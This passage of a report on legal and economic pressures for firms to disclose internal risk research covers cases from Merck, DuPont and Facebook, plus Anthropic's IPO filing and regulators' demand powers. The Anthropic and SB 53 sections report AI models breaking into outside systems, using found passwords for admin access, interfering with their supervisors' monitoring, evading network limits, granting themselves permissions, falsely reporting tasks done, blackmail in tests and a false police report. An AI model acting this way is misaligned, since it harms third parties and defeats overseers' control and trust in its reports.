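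Early and uncertain findings can also be material. Matrixx Initiatives, which sold a cold remedy called Zicam, had received reports from doctors that some users lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that such reports can be material anyway, because investors and doctors act on weaker evidence. An AI developer therefore couldn't dismiss a worrying result just because it came from a small test.

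### New York's loss to Exxon

New York's attorney general began investigating Exxon in 2015, after the press reports about its climate research. The company handed over millions of pages. The state's 2018 lawsuit had a narrower subject, the costs of future climate regulation. Exxon had told investors that its planning accounted for these costs, and the state said it used lower figures internally when it assessed particular projects.

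New York had an unusually favourable law, the Martin Act, under which it did not have to prove that Exxon intended to deceive anyone, but it still lost in December 2019. Justice Barry Ostrager found that the two sets of figures served different purposes and that the state had not shown that any reasonable investor was misled. No investor testified to having been deceived. He wrote that the case was about securities fraud, not climate change, and that his ruling did not absolve Exxon of responsibility for climate change.

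The judge did not decide whether Exxon had misled the public about climate science. An investor can know that burning oil warms the planet and still buy Exxon's shares at a fair price.

### Merck's billion-dollar settlement

Investors did better against Merck. They sued in November 2003, claiming that the company had not believed its own explanation of the VIGOR trial's results, which was that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. When Merck withdrew Vioxx the following year, its shares fell 27% in a day, so this time a health risk had clearly cost investors money.

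Merck answered that the investors had sued too late. The law gave them two years from discovering the violation, and Merck said that the trial results, an FDA warning letter and the first injury suits had alerted them before November 2001. In *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010) the Supreme Court ruled for the investors, holding that the two years begin only when a diligent investor could have discovered the facts of the fraud, including facts that suggest the company acted knowingly. Merck agreed in 2016 to pay $830 million plus legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing.

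That rule helps when a company has hidden what it knew, but Congress also set an outer limit of five years, regardless of what investors could have discovered. Alan Rodgman wrote his report at Reynolds in 1955. Under today's five-year limit, an investor misled that year would have lost the right to sue in 1960, 38 years before outsiders saw the report.

The Merck case was also slow, and outsiders learned about the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials from the injury suits instead. A 1995 law puts investors at a particular disadvantage. It generally stops discovery until a judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, but requires investors to state facts in their complaint that strongly suggest intent. They often need a leak, a government investigation or another lawsuit before they can begin.

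### Facebook's hypothetical risks

Facebook warned investors in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders could misuse its users' data. By then it knew that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse as hypothetical. It neither admitted nor denied the charges.

Shareholders sued on the same theory. Facebook argued that a risk factor describes only what could happen in the future, and that the press had reported the misuse in 2015. A federal appeals court in California let part of the suit proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and dismissed it weeks later without deciding the question, so the case could continue. The appeals court's decision still binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A developer there takes a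 legal risk if it warns that its agents "could" break into other companies' computers when they already have.

Ohio's pension fund for public employees sued Facebook in November 2021 over the research that Frances Haugen had leaked. The fund claimed that Facebook had misled investors about its products' effects on children and that the share price fell when the truth came out, costing shareholders more than $100 billion. Facebook said the suit had no merit. Whatever investors eventually recover, the suit did not bring the research to light, because The Wall Street Journal had already reported on the documents.

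Shareholders of a Delaware company such as Anthropic can also ask to inspect its records without suing for fraud, if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. But since a 2025 change to the law, this right has mostly covered formal records like board minutes and papers given to directors, so shareholders usually couldn't get a test report that never went to the board.

### What Anthropic told investors

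Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially given the SEC a draft registration statement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's risk factors are 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

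Most of the passages that reporters quoted are general warnings. Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that some of its own staff share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning about misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so misaligned behaviour could undermine that research or weaken future models. The models have also become better at hiding what they are doing, and Anthropic says this may make it less able to measure how well aligned they are.

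Some of what the company reports has already happened:

- Four models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version, used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and reached someone's personal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds that Anthropic blamed an error that left the test environment connected to the internet, and said it had notified everyone affected.
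- Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft.
- AI models, including Anthropic's own, tried to interfere with the systems used to test or supervise them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company also admits its monitoring does not cover every use of its models.
- Models in the industry, Anthropic's among them, evaded network restrictions, gave themselves permissions and declared tasks finished without checking the results, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*.

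Anthropic had already announced such break-ins in July and disclosed a further incident in September, so NDTV seems wrong to call the ones in the prospectus "previously undisclosed". The prospectus may have added details, but it did not bring the incidents to light. It doesn't name the organisations, and the passages quoted in the press include no rates of misbehaviour or results from particular tests, which a safety researcher would want most.

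Reporters disagree about how Anthropic's IPO filing describes blackmail by its models, and the difference matters under the Facebook ruling. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes blackmail as something Anthropic fears from future models, while Diario Popular says the filing reports such behaviour as already observed. If the filing presents blackmail as only hypothetical, it understates what Anthropic had already found, because the company reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in artificial test scenarios. But Anthropic published those results itself, so an investor would struggle to show that it had hidden them.

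### Is the filing candid?

Critics think Anthropic's filing plays down the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misaligned behaviour mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Some of its staff have been blunter. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, as saying "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, though he considered the risk from current models low. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, a website, argued that using the staff's language in it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a signed admission, while using milder language would leave one of Anthropic's own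 senior researchers on record contradicting the company.

The company chose the milder language, but that probably doesn't make the filing legally misleading. The rules require companies to discuss risks, but not to give odds. Dario Amodei has also publicly estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, so a buyer could easily have found an estimate.

The filing is fairly candid about events. Few companies going public would volunteer that their product had broken into a stranger's computer, or that they may become worse at checking whether it is safe. The filing's length is weaker evidence of candour. A company can lose a lawsuit over a warning it left out but rarely suffers for adding one, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. As a result, a reader has to find the four break-ins among nearly 70,000 words.

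### The listing, and OpenAI's turn

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 on November 19, which valued the company at about $2 trillion (The Korea Times (2026), *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

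Coverage of Anthropic's listing mentions no shareholder suit. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) describes a case in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm, but those groups are not suing as investors.

Section 11 compensates buyers only for losses below the offer price, so investors would have had no claim while Anthropic's shares traded above the $83 offer price. The shares later fell to just under $74, according to cash.ch's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch*. At that price, a buyer could seek at most about $9 a share, even if she had paid $111.50, and all the buyers together could seek roughly $9 billion. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that the fall had another cause, such as wider worry about spending on AI. The shares recovered to a record high within days.

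Rule 10b-5 covers what Anthropic says from now on. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. Courts often treat such promises as too vague to mislead anyone. But if internal documents later showed that he had approved a release his safety staff considered unsafe, investors could use the promise against the company.

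OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed, and The Korea Times described it as the next major company to go public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firms working on its offering in September. Until OpenAI files a public registration statement, Section 11 doesn't protect its investors. Rule 10b-5 already covers its private share sales, and large investors can demand confidential information before they buy, but the public doesn't see what they receive. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements went to the SEC even though the company had no public shares.

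An OpenAI prospectus would have to address the attack on Hugging Face, the German wiki and the Medicare portal. After the Facebook ruling, its lawyers would be unwise to describe any of these as something that might happen. But all three are already public, so the filing would be more useful if it disclosed incidents or test results unknown outside the company. OpenAI would have to include those only if they were material to investors.

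### Harm that never reaches the share price

Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion discovers a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone start a pandemic that kills 100 million people and bankrupts the company. The shareholders' expected loss is 0.0001 × $2 trillion = $200 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, the same share as the minor repair in the earlier example. The expected number of deaths is 0.0001 × 100 million = 10,000. A public health agency would want to know about the finding at once, but it might not be material under the usual test of probability and magnitude.

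A court might disagree, since news of such a finding could bring regulation and drive customers away. But the finding would then be material because of the scandal, and the company could reasonably expect no scandal if nobody found out. Anthropic's own filing contains a version of the same problem. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the insurers and the company together couldn't pay for all the damage, the victims would bear the rest.

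Investors may not dislike news of a safety problem. Anthropic's shares reached a record high in the same week that a delay of "at least six weeks" to improve a new model's safeguards became known, though other news may explain the rise, and some investors may value caution. A shareholder who sues under Rule 10b-5 has to show that the share price fell because the hidden truth came out, so the suit would fail if news of the safety problem didn't lower the price.

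When a risk is plainly material, a broad warning is often enough. Investors bought Anthropic's shares after the company told them that its technology might end in catastrophe. If a later test shows that one model is much more dangerous than the others, the company can argue that investors already knew about the risk. Investors could respond, as Facebook's shareholders did, that a general warning becomes a half-truth once the company has specific evidence, but they would first have to learn that the test exists.

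## What can regulators compel a firm to hand over?

Investors can't sue over a dangerous test result they have never heard of, and officials can't ask for it by name. A standing duty to report avoids this problem, but the firm still decides whether a finding is serious enough to report. If an agency instead uses its power to demand information, the results depend on what it thinks to ask for.

### DuPont and PFOA

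Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies that make, process or distribute chemicals to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. They must report even without proof that anyone has been harmed. The main exception is for information the company knows the EPA already has.

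DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, warned DuPont of eye defects in unborn rats exposed to the chemical. DuPont tested the blood of women who worked at the plant and found that PFOA had passed from at least one pregnant worker to her baby. By 1991 it also knew that PFOA levels in local drinking water exceeded its own safety guideline for the community. It reported neither finding to the EPA.

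The findings came out through a lawsuit. Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999, and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, found the PFOA records in discovery. Bilott sent them to the EPA in March 2001, about 20 years after the blood tests. The EPA brought a case in 2004, and in December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty its largest of that kind, but the full $16.5 million was less than 0.1% of DuPont's annual sales. DuPont admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the agency.

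Section 8(e) did not bring the research to light, and even the EPA's 1991 amnesty for unreported studies did not produce the blood tests. But the duty to report made DuPont's failure to do so an offence, which the EPA could punish without proving that PFOA had made anyone ill.

### What an agency can demand

The demand powers differ in who can use them, how much they cover and who sees the answers.

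| Power | Trigger | What it covers | If the firm refuses or misleads | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6(b) order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC wants to study a business practice | Written answers to set questions | The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the order | The FTC, which may publish a report without trade secrets |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Possible unfair or deceptive conduct | Documents, written answers and testimony | The same | The FTC, and the public mainly if it sues |
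| State subpoena | A possible breach of state law | Usually documents and testimony | A state court can enforce it | The attorney general, and the public mainly if the state sues |
| Information request under the EU's Digital Services Act | A possible breach by a very large platform | Information about the suspected breach | Fines of up to 1% of turnover for misleading answers | The European Commission |
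| Researcher access under the same act | An approved project on risks to society | Data from the platform | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | The researchers, who must publish their results |
| Article 91 of the EU's AI Act | The Commission wants to check a model developer's compliance | Required documentation and any further information needed | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The Commission |
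| Article 92 of the AI Act | The Article 91 answers fall short, or the Commission is investigating a wide-scale risk | The model itself | The same fines | The Commission and experts it appoints |

The FTC can send a section 6(b) order without suspecting a violation. In October 2026 it sent such orders to nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food delivery firms about how they set prices. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) explains that the agency can go to court if a company doesn't answer within 45 days. In September 2025 the FTC used the same power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they tested their companion chatbots for harm to children. That is close to a request for internal risk research. But a written answer is the company's own description of its tests, so a civil investigative demand for the original documents usually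 reveals more.

The Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers Instagram, but an AI developer comes under these powers only if the Commission designates one of its services. Researcher access is unusual because outside scientists choose the research question, rather than the company or the regulator. They could use it to repeat some of Meta's work on teenagers, but it gives them data and no right to read the company's own studies. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

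Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself, even if the company has done no research. This power is therefore the most useful one against a developer that avoids studying a danger. It is much less useful for a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, two weeks after confirming that it was investigating AI developers, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency.

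The FTC is asking for both incident records and marketing material, which lets it compare what a company knew with what the company told customers. The demands may not cover tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the investigation concerns harm to consumers.

On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites an FTC spokesperson who said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies. By November 4 the agency had not announced a date for the testimony or a case against Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

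The investigation also includes METR, the research group that both companies have used to analyse incidents, and the FTC plans to send demands to outside organisations. An evaluator may have its own copies of test results, so the FTC would not have to rely entirely on a developer's search of its own files.

Most of the incidents behind the investigation were already public, often because the developers had announced them. Regulators may still obtain internal messages showing who knew what and when. They would learn of other dangers only if the wording of their demands happened to cover them.

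Officials can also have political reasons for choosing whom to question. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. Curi's claim seems too strong, since OpenAI received the same kind of document demand and the FTC would not say who else had to testify. Still, a standing duty makes it harder for officials to single out one company, because it applies to every company that meets the legal definition.

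The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up. The task force has told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models immediately. This instruction resembles a standing duty, but it is not a statute, and it is unclear what penalty a company would face for ignoring it.

### The subpoenas from Alabama and California

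Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer-protection law. On September 16 Katherine Robertson, who was leading the investigation, said the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". In *Katherine Robertson*, Knowles (2026) also quotes her as saying that Alabama wanted OpenAI to admit what had gone wrong.

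Robertson's complaint shows that even with a subpoena, a state may have to negotiate or go to court before it learns what it wanted to know. It doesn't show that OpenAI refused to cooperate, since companies often deliver documents in batches and the subpoena was only weeks old. Robertson was also the Republican candidate for attorney general, so she had a reason to sound tough.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI too. He wants to establish whether a developer is legally responsible for cyberattacks its models carry out, including during testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Bonta also enforces SB 53, so the documents could help him check what OpenAI has said under that law. Neither Alabama nor California had announced a finding against the company when these reports appeared, and neither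 was among the eight states that sued it in October.

### Europe's first requests

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their July incidents before announcing them publicly, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Commission officials described these briefings as voluntary.

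The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, which was a Saturday. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler gives August 24, which is probably right because his firm represents model developers in dealings with the AI Office.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding, unlike simple requests in some other areas of EU law, which a company may decline to answer. It says a developer can be fined for ignoring one. The maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of the riskiest models received extra questions about their duties to assess risks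 and report incidents.

The Commission sent two sets of requests and did not name the recipients. One asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety from more than 30 companies. That appears to mix up the two sets, and the number asked about safety may be much smaller.

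In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had published evidence of this problem in September, which made it easy for the Commission to know to ask.

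The Commission has not announced any fines or evaluations under these powers. A group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament has urged it to use all of them and to check companies' claims independently. They argue that the act's strictest rules depend on what developers declare about themselves.

### What developers must report under SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies on standing duties. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) describes four main ones:

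- A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It sets its own standards but must then follow them.
- A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. A large developer has to include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.
- A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
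- A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The summaries of internal use matter most for withheld research, because they can cover models that nobody outside the company can test. But the company writes these summaries, and the state doesn't receive the test results. Legislators also dropped a plan to make the internal assessments public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists this among several concessions to opponents, including removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

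The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer is the only incident that can count without causing harm, and the law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

Under these definitions, many of the incidents that worried the public in 2026 would probably not count. According to Infobae, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide in July, and the company revealed this in October. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody either, and OpenAI could argue that its agents broke into another company's systems without deceiving OpenAI itself.

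### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

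OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this one did not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on indirect measures. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

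The complaint shows one benefit of SB 53. The Midas Project could compare two public documents, the framework and the report on the model, without a leak or a court order. But it could not examine all the evidence behind OpenAI's judgement about autonomy. If a company can wait until it releases a model to explain what its framework means, the framework doesn't constrain it much.

### New York's shorter deadline

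Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

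OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. A 72-hour deadline would have required it to report much sooner, but only if the rule counted the breach as a safety incident. A short deadline also would not make a company notice a problem any sooner.

### When the government keeps the answers secret

Most of these powers get research to officials but not to the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public-records law, and only staff who need the summaries may see them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report starting in 2027, but its figures will be anonymous and combined, so a reader might learn that several incidents occurred but not which models were involved.

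FTC investigations are also confidential. Chris Mufarrige, who leads the agency's consumer-protection work, declined to discuss non-public investigations when senators asked him about Google's use of AI in schools, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. A 2023 FTC demand to OpenAI became public because The Washington Post obtained a copy.

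The federal government has kept secret even the rules for its own review of AI models. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for examining advanced models before release, and it planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's argument that officials were deciding, without oversight from Congress or the public, which models companies could release.

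On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. They included the seven-page framework, a draft executive order and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could use a model before its release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report on a small news site, quotes the government's warning of "grave damage to national security". The report had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

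The security argument has some force, because attackers who knew which companies had early access to a model that can find software flaws could try to steal it from the least protected one. But the government withheld the draft order, which it cited as the record on the framework's legal authority, on grounds such as confidential legal advice, not national security. None of the 30 records appears to be a company's risk research, so the refusal shows how secretive the government is about the process, not that it is hiding a particular danger.

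In a separate decision earlier in 2026, administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI-testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the unit continued to evaluate models internally.

Reports can stay secret for reasons other than security. In 2021 The Intercept reported that the EPA had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports about chemicals since January 2019 but had made only one available in its public database. The agency later resumed publishing them. Confidential reports are still useful if officials act on them, but the FDA had evidence against Vioxx for years while doctors kept prescribing it.

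SB 53 has a better rule for the documents that developers must publish. A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If California applied the same rule to incident reports, the state could name the model and the type of failure without publishing instructions for an attack.

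## Does forced disclosure make firms stop studying their risks?

A firm can avoid a duty to hand over research by not doing the research. Economists have argued about how serious this problem is and whether firms need a legal duty to disclose at all.

### Why silence might give a firm away

Around 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that firms would reveal bad news even if no law required it, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five firms sell similar products that cause an average of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 of harm per customer. Each firm knows its own figure, and customers can check any figure a firm publishes. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, $3, so the two safest firms gain by publishing. The silent firms now average $4, so the $3 firm publishes as well. That raises the average to $4.50, and the $4 firm follows. Only the most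 dangerous firm is left, and customers can work out its figure from its silence.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models disclosure with a salesman and a buyer. The salesman may hide facts but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. This result holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something. In a second version, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. An AI developer that runs hundreds of tests and publishes a few dozen results has much the same choice about what to show.

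### When outsiders can't tell who has looked

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has nothing to report.

Suppose 100 firms sell products that cause harm spread evenly between $0 and $100 per customer, and half of the firms have studied how much harm their products cause. Firms that find less than about $59 of harm will publish their findings, and the rest will keep quiet. The silent group then contains 50 firms that never looked, with an average harm of $50, and about 21 that looked and found an average of $79. Customers assume that any silent firm causes the group's average harm, which is about $59, so a firm that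 found $70 of harm gains by hiding it.

If a share p of the firms have looked, the cut-off is

100 × (1 − √(1 − p)) ÷ p

When half of firms have looked, about 41% of those that looked hide the result. That share falls to 24% when 90% have looked, 9% when 99% have, and zero when all have, which is complete unravelling. Dye similarly concludes in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether a firm has information. Making firms list the studies they have done would therefore help, even without the results. The Food and Drug Administration's records of antidepressant trials worked partly in this way.

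### Studying more when hiding is allowed

If customers can't tell from a firm's silence that it is hiding bad results, the law can require the firm to disclose them. But in Polinsky and Shavell's model (*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2010), firms do less research under such a duty than when disclosure is voluntary. A firm in the model can pay to study how much harm its product causes. The study is worth more when disclosure is voluntary, because the firm can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Doing no study also hurts the firm more when disclosure is voluntary, because customers suspect that it is hiding a bad result. Under a duty to disclose, they would believe that it doesn't know how harmful the product is.

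Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society as a whole. But the extra research that firms do under voluntary disclosure helps customers only when the results are good, because customers then buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided, while firms keep bad results hidden. For dangerous findings, this is a weak argument for voluntary disclosure. It would be stronger if firms used bad results to fix their products quietly, but in the model they choose their precautions before they do the study.

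The choice between the two rules doesn't matter under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so they don't need the information to decide what to buy. If they can also protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with meals, the firm has a reason to publish even bad news, because it pays less compensation when customers are careful. But this only works if the firm really does pay for all the harm. The cigarette makers paid smokers nothing for decades, and an AI developer could not pay for a catastrophe.

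Polinsky and Shavell add that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if the government could also control how much research firms do. In practice, regulators know too little to do this well. For instance, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

### Why makers of toxic products choose ignorance

Wendy Wagner argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that injury lawsuits discourage research even where no rule requires disclosure. A plaintiff usually has no case without research on the product's harm, which gives firms what Wagner calls an "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer whose own study supplies that evidence faces a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a firm that did the best testing available at the time, but others don't, and the plaintiff typically chooses where to sue.

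She also cites earlier work by Shavell, who found that if a firm's liability depends on what it actually knew instead of what it should have known, information can have a negative value for the firm, which would then turn down even a free study.

To check the theory, Wagner counted the patents and safety studies that mentioned 43 chemicals. There were typically between 10 and 1,000 patents for every toxicity study. The correlation between patents and long-term animal studies was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the chemicals that inventors used most did not get more long-term testing. Researchers at universities and research institutes wrote 95% of the 195 studies of people.

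These figures fit the theory but don't prove it. The 43 chemicals were among the least studied on a federal list, so they aren't typical. Firms may also have skipped the tests to save money. Wagner concedes that some may have tested in secret but doubts this was common, given what happened to firms caught with damaging studies.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its product is dangerous, and a $1 million study would settle the question. If the firm finds a danger and discloses it, it pays $50 million for warnings and repairs and has no further liability. If a danger surfaces that the firm didn't disclose, it pays $30 million if it never did the study, but $100 million if it hid the result.

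With a 30% chance that a real danger surfaces, the expected costs are:

- No study: 0.2 × 0.3 × $30 million = $1.8 million
- Study and hide: $1 million + 0.2 × 0.3 × $100 million = $7 million
- Study and disclose: $1 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $11 million

If the chance of surfacing rises to 80%, skipping the study costs the firm $4.8 million, studying and hiding any danger costs $17 million, and studying and disclosing it costs $11 million. Disclosing becomes cheaper than hiding once the chance passes 50%, where the expected penalty for hiding a danger equals the $50 million cost of disclosing it. So leaks, lawsuits and subpoenas that make exposure more likely can lead a firm that has done a study to publish it. But in both cases the firm saves most by not doing the study, and this holds even if exposure is certain ($6 million, against $11 million for studying and disclosing). The example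 counts only the firm's costs, and its customers may suffer far more harm than the firm pays for.

### What happened to Meta's research

Meta is the most prominent recent case of a company whose research was used against it, but nobody has published a measurement of how its research changed afterwards. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March 2026 trials, said research teams once had relative freedom and no longer seem to, according to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*. The two virtual-reality researchers who testified to the Senate in 2025 made similar allegations, which Meta denies.

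These accounts suggest that Meta's managers and lawyers controlled research more tightly after Frances Haugen's leak in 2021, but they don't show that the company stopped studying its risks. By its own account, Meta approved many studies after the leak, and its staff still had data on teenagers' safety in 2023. The end of Project Mercury, the experiment on leaving Facebook, isn't good evidence that the leak discouraged research, because the plaintiffs attribute it to the study's result, not the leak. To measure the leak's effect, someone would have to count Meta's studies of harm before and after 2021 and compare the trend with that of similar companies.

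Recent job cuts at Meta are also poor evidence that forced disclosure makes firms stop studying their risks. Meta laid off about 700 people in March 2026, many of them in its virtual-reality division. NPR's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026) describes the layoffs as part of a retreat from virtual reality. In the autumn, Meta dismissed AI safety specialists it had hired in June from the start-up Virtue AI. A spokesman blamed a clash of working styles and said that safety research would continue (전, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, 2026). Neither report links the cuts to a fear of lawsuits.

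Older cases give better evidence that legal risk discourages firms from looking for risks in their products. Chemical companies said that, before the EPA's 1991 amnesty, high penalties had kept them from searching their files. R.J. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory before any court had forced the industry's files open, so the prospect of losing lawsuits may have been enough to prompt the closure.

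### Predictions after the verdicts

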